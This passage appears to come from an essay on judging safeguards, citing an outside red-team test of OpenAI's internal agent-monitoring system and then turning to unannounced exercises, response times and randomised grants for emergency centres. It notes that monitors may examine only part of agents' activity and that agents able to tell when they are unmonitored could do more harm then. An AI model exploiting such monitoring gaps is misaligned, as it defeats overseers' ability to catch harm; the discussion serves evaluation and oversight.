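A tailored safeguard can also look better than it is. OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally for signs of misalignment. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week outside test of this system by one employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one of Redwood Research. The testers could read the company's internal code and documents, and they interviewed about a dozen employees. They found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about and gave it a 61-page report.

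In three weeks, two outsiders found faults in a company's defence against a named threat, even though the company had expert staff. The review also shows why tailored measures are easier to improve. The testers knew what the monitoring was supposed to catch, so they could look for ways it might fail, but nobody could examine a society's general resilience so directly.

The test covered the system as it stood on 21 July and excluded changes OpenAI was already making. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI says it has since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated those fixes.

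Part of the exercise was to estimate how much of the agents' activity the system monitored. An ordinary accuracy test may not measure this. In a hypothetical example, a monitor catches 95 per cent of the harmful actions it examines, but examines only 60 per cent of what the agents do. If harmful actions are equally common in monitored and unmonitored activity, it catches 57 per cent of them. It catches fewer if agents can tell when they are unmonitored and do more harm then.

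Tests also miss what their designers didn't think of, such as the hostile views of the model trained on insecure code. Even a perfect result shows only that a defence works against the tested threat. A DNA supplier that refused every suspicious order would have shown that its screening works, but not that engineered pandemics are a bigger danger than misaligned AI.

### Checks a funder could ask for

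A funder can't wait for a catastrophe to find out whether a general measure works, but it can make testing a condition of a grant. The foundation with 100 million dollars could ask its national emergency centre to take part in unannounced exercises. Defence Online (2026) reported in July 2026 that Britain's next big home defence exercise, ALBISTON SHADOW, will involve ministers and hundreds of officials in 2027. With that much notice, staff can reread their plans and make sure the right people are at work. An unannounced call at 3 a.m. on a Sunday would test whether the centre can be reached when staff haven't prepared.

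Unannounced exercises are practical only on a small scale. Planners can rarely call hundreds of officials away from their work without warning, and a hospital can't safely rehearse a power cut during surgery. An unannounced exercise may therefore test whether staff can be reached more than how they make hard decisions, such as whether to shut down a data centre. Passing a few exercises also proves little. An organisation that fails a quarter of the time has about a one in three chance of passing four exercises in a row, and nearly a 6 per cent chance of passing ten.

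The centre could record how long it took to confirm a report, reach someone with legal authority and get a decision, and a funder could compare these times from year to year. If a decision took two days, the centre would be too slow for a five-hour attack like the one in the AI Security Institute's hardest test.

A target for speed may encourage staff to act before they have checked the facts. Exercises should therefore include some reports that turn out to be harmless, and the funder should count wrong decisions as well as hours taken. Response times from real emergencies can also mislead. Haider and colleagues measured how fast each country responded by the date of its first confirmed Covid-19 case. Countries with a higher risk of importing the virus from China tended to find their first case sooner, so an early date could reflect exposure as much as skill.

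A funder can partly solve this problem by choosing at random who gets help first. If 40 hospitals want money for emergency preparation and there is enough for 20 this year, the funder could draw lots and then run the same exercise at all 40. The two groups should be similar in wealth and management, which the studies of the Global Health Security Index could not ensure. A funder can't do this with a single national centre. The results from the hospitals would also apply only to emergencies that resembled the exercise.

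Independent stress tests, like the one at OpenAI, go deeper than an exercise because the testers can read the plans, question the staff and look for ways to make the response fail. The funder should pay the testers itself, since a tester who depends on the centre for future work has a reason to be lenient. It should also let them choose some of the scenarios, because the centre may otherwise prepare only for the ones it knows. The testers can still find only the failures they think of, and their findings go out of date as the centre and the threats change. The funder could hold back some of the grant until the same testers have returned and checked the fixes.
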